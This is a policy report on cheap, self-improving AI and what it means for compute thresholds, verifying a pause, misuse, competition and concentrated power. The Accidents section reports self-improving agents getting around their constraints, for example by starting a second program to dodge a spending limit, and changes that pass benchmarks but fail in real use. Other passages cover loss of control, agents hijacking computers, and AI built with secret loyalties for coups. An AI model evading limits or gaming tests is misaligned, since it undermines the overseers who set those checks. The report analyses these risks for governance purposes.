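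A self-improving scaffold adds little or nothing to the training compute counted toward regulatory thresholds. The Darwin Gödel Machine did no training. Karpathy's autoresearch trained models, but even at an H100's full speed, its 700 runs would have used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, a fifty-thousandth of the EU threshold. The thresholds also apply to each model separately. A developer could train 10,000 experimental models with 10²² FLOP each, using ten times the EU threshold in total, although each model would use only a thousandth of it.

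How much the law can still do depends on where the agent's model comes from. If the developer rents a frontier model, the company that provides it has legal duties and can see how customers use it. If the developer downloads an open-weight model, the original company may have the same duties but can't see what the developer does with it. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A university that modified a very large open-weight model might therefore count as a frontier developer, but without $500 million in revenue it would avoid the strictest duties.

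The EU has more room to act. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing a systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains that the rules may apply even to models that a company never releases. But the Commission has to know that a model exists before it can act.

Self-improvement also makes it harder to say what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer that uses a regulated model to discover a much better design, then trains a new model with that design and stays below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the law should apply to the new model because a regulated one helped to invent it, and whether it should also apply to models that use any design the new model discovers. They would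 also have to decide whether to count failed runs, the compute that generates artificial data, and, if a model keeps learning after release, everything it does from then on.

Falling costs and the expected growth in the number of large models are reasons to raise the compute threshold so that it covers only the most powerful models, while more efficient methods are a reason to lower it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run could drop from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI forecast of about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But if methods become three times as efficient every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²³ in a little over six years. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission uses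 10²³ FLOP to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. At the 1.5-fold yearly rate found in small training runs, the same reduction would take 17 years.

The Commission can change the EU threshold in response to better algorithms or hardware. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but it hadn't committed to a change (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

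### Anthropic's case for an option to pause

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, so that society and safety research can keep up. The company didn't propose to stop alone. It argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in front, and that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could make everyone less safe. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

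A pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each would also need good evidence that the others had stopped. Anthropic thinks verifying this would be harder than monitoring missiles, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many ordinary uses, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified other agreements, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but they needed decades to build the systems and the trust.

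In September, Amodei called for slower progress rather than a stop. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, with desks, badges and almost the same access as its own risk staff. Amodei also asked the US government to let competitors discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Finland and Norway are leading a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU, but that the US government opposes international regulation.

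Cheap self-improvement would make a pause harder to verify in several ways:

1. Inspectors need to know who could continue. If progress takes huge clusters, they can start with a short list of data centres. If a few chips are enough, they also have to consider universities, ordinary companies and individuals.
2. They need some sign that work is going on. A large data centre has unusual power lines and cooling equipment, but a few servers fit in any office.
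3. They have to tell forbidden work from permitted work. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold uses chips in much the same way as an agent that writes business software. Inspectors might have to read the code and prompts, which people have good reasons to keep private.
4. They have to find violations early. A project that discovers a more efficient method needs fewer chips for its next round, so each success makes it easier to hide.
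5. They need to know that a violation is really over. Inspectors can watch someone destroy a missile, but they can't prove that nobody has kept a copy of a better training program.

This table gives rough numbers for the first problem. It assumes that chips run at 40 per cent of an H100's top speed for 90 days, and uses the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

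| Compute for one round of self-improvement | H100s needed | Clusters of that size the world's chips could form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 33,000 | 600 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,300 | 6,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 33 | 600,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1 | 20 million |

A short pause might not have to include small developers. The best open-weight models are at least four months behind the frontier on most tests, and their developers might take longer than that to catch up if the leaders stopped releasing better models to learn from. But a pause of several years would have to include small developers, and it would have to include many more of them if self-improvement needed little compute.

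### Would training still need a large cluster?

These problems are much smaller if training a dangerous system will still take a lot of compute, as an essay on the forum LessWrong argues in disputing Byrnes's gaming-GPU estimate. Most known ways to learn from less data use more compute, so the essay concludes that much more efficient algorithms are unlikely to make compute governance irrelevant.

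Experiments with self-improving agents mostly support this, since nearly all depended on models that someone else had trained at large scale. For now, rules on large training runs apply to the companies whose models small developers build on.

However, the essay's estimated lower limit on the compute needed to train human-level AI, a thousand times that of the best gaming GPU, is too low to guarantee that the current thresholds would work. In the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for AI training, a thousand RTX 4090s have about the same top speed as 167 H100s, and in a year they could perform at most 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the EU threshold. If about a thousand cards are enough, a well-funded university could train the system without drawing much attention, though regulators could hardly miss a project that needed a million.

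The essay expresses much less confidence about how much compute is needed to run a finished model. A human-level model might fit on a gaming GPU even if training it took a huge cluster. It probably couldn't improve itself much on that GPU, because continued learning would take too much compute. But people could still use it to do harm, and if its developer had released the weights, nobody could take back the copies.

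### Misuse

Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could have made them from common materials, governments probably couldn't have stopped everyone who wanted to use them.

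Bostrom hypothesizes that continued invention will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop people who plan crimes in secret, countries can't reliably act together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. If dangerous AI requires a lot of compute, the need for chips limits who can build it, just as the need for enriched uranium limits who can build nuclear weapons. Self-improvement that needs little compute would remove that obstacle.

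The number of people with access could then matter more than how trustworthy they are on average. Suppose each organisation with a dangerous system has a one in 5,000 chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. The yearly risk is 0.1 per cent with five organisations, about 10 per cent with 500, and 98 per cent with 20,000.

This example assumes that the organisations act independently and that nobody can stop an attack. The second assumption may well be wrong. Large developers could use the same efficient methods to build stronger systems (the performance effect), which could help defenders. Some attacks may also need many agents at once. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents working together could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A small group of attackers might not have enough compute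 to run that many agents, although it could get more by hijacking other people's machines.

If one person could use a technology to destroy a city, governments might have to watch everyone to prevent it. Bostrom discusses such surveillance as a possible remedy but warns that it could make despotism easier. As long as dangerous AI needs large clusters, governments can monitor a few hundred data centres instead.

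### Accidents

Careful people with good intentions can also have accidents, so choosing trustworthy users is not enough to prevent them. Sakana AI has seen these failures in its own self-improving systems:

- Evolutionary loops drift away from the conditions they were meant for. For example, an agent that repeatedly rewrites itself to answer short English questions might get worse at long ones in French.
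- Self-modifications pass benchmarks but fail in deployment, perhaps because the benchmark leaves out something that matters in real use.
- Agents find shortcuts around their constraints. An agent with a spending limit might, for instance, start a second program that the limit doesn't apply to.

Sakana AI doesn't say how often these failures happened or how serious they were, but it treats them as the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement.

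The more changes a system makes to itself, the more likely it is that at least one adds a fault the tests miss. If each accepted change has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one such fault is 7 per cent after seven changes and 87 per cent after 200. Anthropic worries about a more dangerous form of this problem, in which the rare misbehaviour in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

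A small developer may also be able to afford a self-improvement loop but not the tests that would show whether the result is safe. Checking ShinkaEvolve's new loss function took more compute than finding it, and Weco couldn't afford a conclusive test of whether its agent had become a better improver.

On the other hand, an accident with a weak system would probably do less damage, and many minor failures could serve as warnings before a serious one. Those warnings only work if developers report the failures, and these laws don't require developers below the thresholds to report incidents.

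### How wider access could improve safety

Outsiders can currently study frontier self-improvement only as far as the companies allow. Anthropic, for example, cut material from METR's report. If universities could run similar systems themselves, they could test the companies' claims without permission.

Universities could also repeat experiments that are too expensive for one group. If 20 universities each ran Weco's test and combined their results, they would reduce the random error by a factor of about 4.5. SB 53 might help, since it also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)).

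Anthropic's $18,000 project with automated alignment researchers suggests that AI can make safety research cheaper. Sakana AI has promised to publish its results, including negative ones, and to build verifiable safeguards into its self-improvement loops from the start. If the company describes a safeguard that failed, other laboratories can avoid relying on it. But detailed reports could also help people build self-improving systems without the safeguards.

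Defenders would gain the same tools as attackers. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model to help them secure their software. In the first weeks, the model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important systems, and Anthropic says that fixing flaws quickly is now harder for defenders than finding them. Giving every defender a better model would therefore help less than expected unless the model could also repair the software and people installed the repairs. Even if defenders fixed 99 per cent of 10,000 flaws, 100 would remain for attackers to use.

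### Policies and what they assume about compute

| Policy | What it assumes | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training-compute thresholds | Dangerous models need large training runs | Scaffolds and efficient small models |
| Developer-based rules | Dangerous systems come from organisations that spend heavily | Small developers |
| Staged release | Others will need time to build an equally capable system | Developers who get there independently |
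| Monitoring of cloud use | Dangerous work needs a noticeable amount of rented compute | Small jobs and privately owned chips |
| Capability-based rules | No minimum compute, but regulators can find and test the system | Systems that nobody reports |

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour developer-based rules, which could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or compute. Such rules would cover a company that trains thousands of small experimental models or improves agents it never sells. They could also require the company to protect new algorithms from theft and watch for sabotage by its own staff. The spending threshold is hard to set. A threshold of $500 million a year on R&D compute, for example, would exempt a developer that spent as much as MiniMax ($141 million) or Z.ai ($216 million), even though both companies make models close to the frontier.

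Staged release gives defenders time to prepare before everyone else gets a new capability. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking tests, so a developer that kept a model private could give defenders roughly that long. If self-improvement needs little compute, this period might be shorter, because other developers could reach the same capability without waiting for the model's release.

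Cloud companies know who rents their chips and how many, so they can help monitor large projects. The new US rule on chips for Chinese customers starts at about 760 H100s. To catch a self-improvement loop running on eight H100s, a cloud company would have to examine the work of a huge number of ordinary customers, and it would still miss anyone who owned their own chips.

Maldonado prefers a legal definition based on dangerous capabilities, which a US government centre would update as technology advances. Under this definition, a model would not be treated as harmless just because it took little compute to train. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous properties, and that these properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess.

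If small developers continue to depend on frontier models, developer-based rules look like the best of these options. They apply to the companies whose models the others build on, and they can require capability tests before a company releases weights, which it cannot recall. If small developers no longer need those models, governments will have to do more to limit the damage, for instance by helping hospitals and power companies patch their software quickly. That work is useful however much compute an attacker needs.

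## Competition if self-improvement needs little compute

Self-improvement that needs little compute would also change who profits from AI and who controls it. The effect would depend on whether everyone could use the method and whether extra compute still improved the results.

### Three cases

Suppose someone finds a self-improvement method that can develop, for $10 million, a system that would otherwise cost $1 billion.

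| | Cheap and public | Cheap but secret | Cheap to start, better with more compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers | Lose their hold on existing capabilities | Gain if they own the method, face a cheaper rival if they don't | Keep or extend their lead |
| Cloud owners | Gain only if total use grows enough | Gain if the owner rents chips to serve customers | Gain the most |
| Start-ups | Can enter easily but can't charge much | The owner gains and the others lose | Can enter but must keep raising money |
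| States | Can build their own systems | Depend on the owner, or on the country where it is based | Can afford useful systems but not the best |
| Users | Get low prices and plenty of choice | Get a good product with few alternatives | Get cheap systems but pay more for the best |

If the method is public, competition forces companies to pass most of the saving on to users. The cost of development, spread over 10 billion uses, falls from 10 cents a use to 0.1 cents, and any company that tries to keep the difference will lose customers to rivals that charge less. To stand out, a start-up then needs something its rivals can't download, such as a hospital's records.

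If the method is secret, its owner can keep the saving. Rivals still have to recover 10 cents a use, so the owner can charge 9 cents, take their customers and make about $890 million on 10 billion uses. This advantage lasts only until rivals work out the method, hire someone who knows it or distil the model. A small owner might prefer to sell the company. Baidu paid 1 billion yuan in July for a stake in a Chinese start-up working on self-improvement, according to Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026).

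In the third case, anyone can run the loop, but a larger budget brings more improvement. If a university runs it on ten H100s and a company runs it on 1,000, the company can do 100 times as many experiments. If the return to research in the economic models is *r*, meaning that methods improve by *r* per cent for each 1 per cent rise in research effort, the company's methods end up 100ʳ times as efficient as the university's, and its effective compute is 100 × 100ʳ times as large.

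| Return to research | Company's advantage in methods | Advantage in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (extra experiments find nothing) | None | 100× |
| 0.1 | 1.6× | 160× |
| 0.37 | 5.5× | 550× |
| 1 | 100× | 10,000× |

The last row uses Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for frontier developers. The 0.37 comes from applying their calculation to the slower progress in small training runs. Nobody knows whether an automated loop would have similar returns.

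If the company published its methods, its advantage would drop back to 100-fold in every row. A 100-fold advantage still corresponds to about 30 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, almost twice the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. But the university would have a much better model than it could have made alone, and that model might be good enough for tasks where performance beyond some level isn't useful.

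### Why efficiency can raise demand for compute

In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption because it makes the resource cheaper to use. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, applies this rebound effect to AI chips.

Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for each task by a factor of ten, and prices fall to match. Total compute then halves if people run five times as many tasks, and doubles if they run 20 times as many. Doubling requires demand to be quite sensitive to price, which is plausible for AI agents because a customer who can afford one agent may have work for a hundred.

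Recent spending fits this pattern:

- Nvidia shipped 3.7 million data-centre GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, despite large gains in efficiency, as The Chancery Lane Project, a legal climate charity, notes.
- Meta raised its planned AI spending for 2025 to between $60 billion and $65 billion, days after DeepSeek released a model that was unusually cheap to train (Markman Capital Insight's *The Jevons Paradox*).
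- Uber used up its AI budget for 2026 in four months as its staff used Claude Code more, and has since capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to Fortune (2026).
- Anthropic signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to the headline of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

None of this proves that efficiency caused the increase, since models also became more useful and investors were eager to pay for growth. Meta can't have planned a budget of that size in a few days, so the timing shows only that Meta didn't cut its spending in response to DeepSeek's efficiency. Uber's cap shows that customers' budgets have limits too.

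More use doesn't guarantee more revenue, either. Divergent Compute's *Jevons or DWDM?* compares AI with the telecoms crash, when internet traffic kept growing but the price of capacity fell so fast that the industry collapsed. If prices fall tenfold and use rises eightfold, revenue falls by a fifth. Cloud owners with large debts could then lose money even as use of their data centres grew.

A strong rebound in demand for compute hurts universities. Each experiment needs less compute, but universities have to rent it in competition with everyone else who has found new uses for it. GPU rental prices rose in early 2026 even though methods were improving.

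### Start-ups built on the idea

Investors put over $3 billion into self-improvement start-ups in six months and over $5 billion since the start of the year, by Huxiu's incomplete count in October. This table adds two companies with related aims, and shows how many H100s each sum could rent for a year at $3 an hour if the company spent it on nothing else:

| Company | Main idea | Raised | H100s for a year |
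| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery Loop | Automated research loops | $1.2 billion | 46,000 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Self-improvement | $1.1 billion | 42,000 |
| Recursive | AI that researches its own improvement | $650 million | 25,000 |
| Mirendil | Selling AI that improves AI | $200 million | 7,600 |
| Sakana AI, latest round | Self-improvement on modest compute | $200 million | 7,600 |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from much less data | $180 million | 6,800 |

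Even the largest sum would pay for less than 3 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025. These companies have to find better methods to compete, but that doesn't mean they expect to need little compute.

Recursive clearly plans to use a lot of compute for self-improvement. In July it agreed to spend $410 million with Amazon's cloud service over several years, about two-thirds of the money it had raised. The company has about 25 employees and expects this to be its smallest such deal, according to Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, says the company is "less about headcount and more about agent count". At $3 per chip-hour and 40 per cent of peak speed, $410 million would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the estimated training compute of GPT-5.

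Amazon's head of start-ups says in the company's announcement (Amazon, 2026) that self-improving AI "creates a compounding demand for compute". Amazon has an interest in saying this because it sells compute, but Recursive's spending plans are consistent with the claim. Recursive says its system has set records on three benchmarks, including two for training small language models quickly. These results are similar to those of Karpathy's autoresearch and don't show that the system can build a better successor. Huxiu found no company that had made the full self-improvement loop work.

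EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that Discovery Loop, led by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops since August with a founding team of 43. We can't conclude much from the number of loops without knowing how much compute each one used or whether later loops worked better than earlier ones.

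Mirendil's founders left Anthropic to sell self-improving AI research to everyone, according to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026). If the company succeeds, customers without large clusters could use a self-improvement loop, but they would be renting it from Mirendil.

Flapping Airplanes is betting on sample efficiency in the strict sense. One of its investors argues in Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* that data now limits AI more than compute does. The founders hope to help businesses that have little data of their own. But according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), co-founder Aidan Smith suspects that data-efficient models won't be cheaper to run and may be larger than today's, with the human brain as a precedent. That fits the experiments in which saving data usually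 took extra compute.

Of the companies in this group, Sakana AI most directly promises to need less compute. David Ha calls foundation models one of the fastest-depreciating assets in history and says the company deliberately avoided spending its early money on training large ones (杨 (2026), in *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产*). But its ambitions have grown. When it announced its self-improvement laboratory, it invited engineers who can "manage massive distributed compute topologies", and it later advertised a job that involves working towards "frontier-scale systems".

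### Japan's national infrastructure

Japan is building the kind of national compute that Sakana AI has in mind. The government will provide up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years for a domestic AI model, with later payments tied to progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*). Noetra, a company funded by 44 Japanese firms and led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, will develop the model. NVIDIA will supply 27,500 of its new Rubin GPUs for a 140-megawatt data centre (NVIDIA, 2026).

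IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) says the centre should open in June 2028 with at least 30 times the top speed of ABCI 3.0, Japan's leading AI computing platform. ABCI 3.0 has about 6,100 H200 chips, which are as fast as H100s, so the new centre would have at least 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is modest compared with the hyperscalers, and about a tenth of what OpenAI was already using in December 2025. But in 90 days the centre could still perform several times as much computation as GPT-5's training is estimated to have used.

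The plan doesn't depend on self-improvement. Noetra is concentrating on robots and factories, where Japanese manufacturers have data that American and Chinese developers lack, and its president calls its aim a "third option" for the world, according to yam News' *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). If self-improvement needs little compute, Japan will have more than enough. Otherwise, the centre may still produce good robots but will probably be too small to keep up with frontier developers.

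The Japanese government is backing large national infrastructure, but it also supports Sakana AI, a company that hopes to need less of it, through a separate programme called Geniac. Sakana AI will use a Japanese cloud provider for its Geniac project (Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*).

Noetra will share its models' pretrained weights with Japanese developers and companies, subject to security rules. This would make the weights a public good within Japan but not elsewhere. Other governments are buying shares in AI companies instead. Britain's Sovereign AI fund invested in Ineffable's first funding round, and a Shanghai state fund has invested in three Chinese self-improvement start-ups. Shareholders earn more if a company's method stays secret, so these governments may have less reason to want it published.

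### Concentrated power and crowded races

If only one organisation had a powerful self-improvement loop, it might gain far more than market share. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for Forethought, argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could become easier:

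1. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Past coups needed many people to cooperate, and some could refuse.
2. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later uses.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons development.

Self-improvement matters most for the third. If it puts one developer far ahead, nobody else will have AI good enough to detect or resist what that developer does. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) lists automated AI research and the speed of improvement among the risk factors. The argument is about systems that don't exist yet, so it relies on reasoning about how people have gained and lost power rather than on experiments.

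Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders, auditing them for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical government systems from several independent providers. A public method of self-improvement that needs little compute would help by creating more providers. It would do less about the first two dangers, since a president could also build an obedient army with a model that anyone can download. A secret method that needs little compute could be worse than today's situation, because a project with 25 employees has fewer people who might object than one with thousands, and it doesn't need a data centre that outsiders would notice.

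The opposing worry is that having many rivals would make developers race harder and cut safety work. Suppose a developer wants to spend a month testing a new system, and each rival has a 5 per cent chance of releasing something similar in that time. The chance that at least one rival releases first is 19 per cent with four rivals and over 99 per cent with 100. With 100 rivals, the developer may decide that a month is too long to wait.

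But the pressure to skip tests also depends on how much a developer gains by being first. If rivals can copy a public method within weeks, a month's delay costs little more than a month's sales. Even two rivals have a strong reason to skip the tests if the first to start a self-improvement loop can stay ahead permanently. The worst case is therefore many competitors and a permanent lead for the first, which could happen if the loop takes little compute to start but works much better with more.

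A small number of independent developers, with outside auditors, might avoid the worst of both problems. Governments would not depend on a single supplier, and there would be few enough developers to agree on common testing rules. If self-improvement needed little compute, however, it would be hard to keep the number of developers small, because anyone who disliked the rules could start another project.

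### What else a developer needs

Data can be as hard to obtain as chips. IDC thinks the success of Japan's project depends on whether the 44 companies share their most valuable factory data, which is confidential and would have to be pooled with competitors' data. Each company may also demand a model suited to its own products, so a shared model might not be ideal for any of them. Better sample efficiency would reduce the amount of data each company had to share, but a model still can't learn about a process if no company shares data on it.

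Skilled staff are scarce too. IDC says only a few people in Japan can build a foundation model from scratch, and Noetra has put some of them in charge. According to Huxiu, most of the best-funded American and British start-ups come from former researchers at frontier developers, while the Chinese ones more often come from universities. If AI agents could do more of the research, a small team would need fewer specialists, but someone would still have to judge whether the evaluator rewarded the right thing.

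Licences limit what developers may do with models they didn't train. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that permits distillation, while Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. A university can probably pay to use Claude to improve its own scaffold, but it would break the terms if it trained a rival general-purpose model on Claude's answers. The terms therefore most restrict the kind of self-improvement loop that could eventually make the university independent of outside developers.

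Until then, a provider can raise its prices, withdraw a model or refuse a customer. Faisal (2026) reports in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* that besides Fugu, which directs other companies' models, Sakana AI offers Namazu, which adapts open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek to Japanese. A provider can cut off Fugu's access to a rented model at any time. Meta and DeepSeek can't take back weights that Sakana AI has already downloaded, but they could stop releasing new ones. Sawara, which Sakana AI is now training from scratch, would remove both risks if it were good enough to replace these companies' models.
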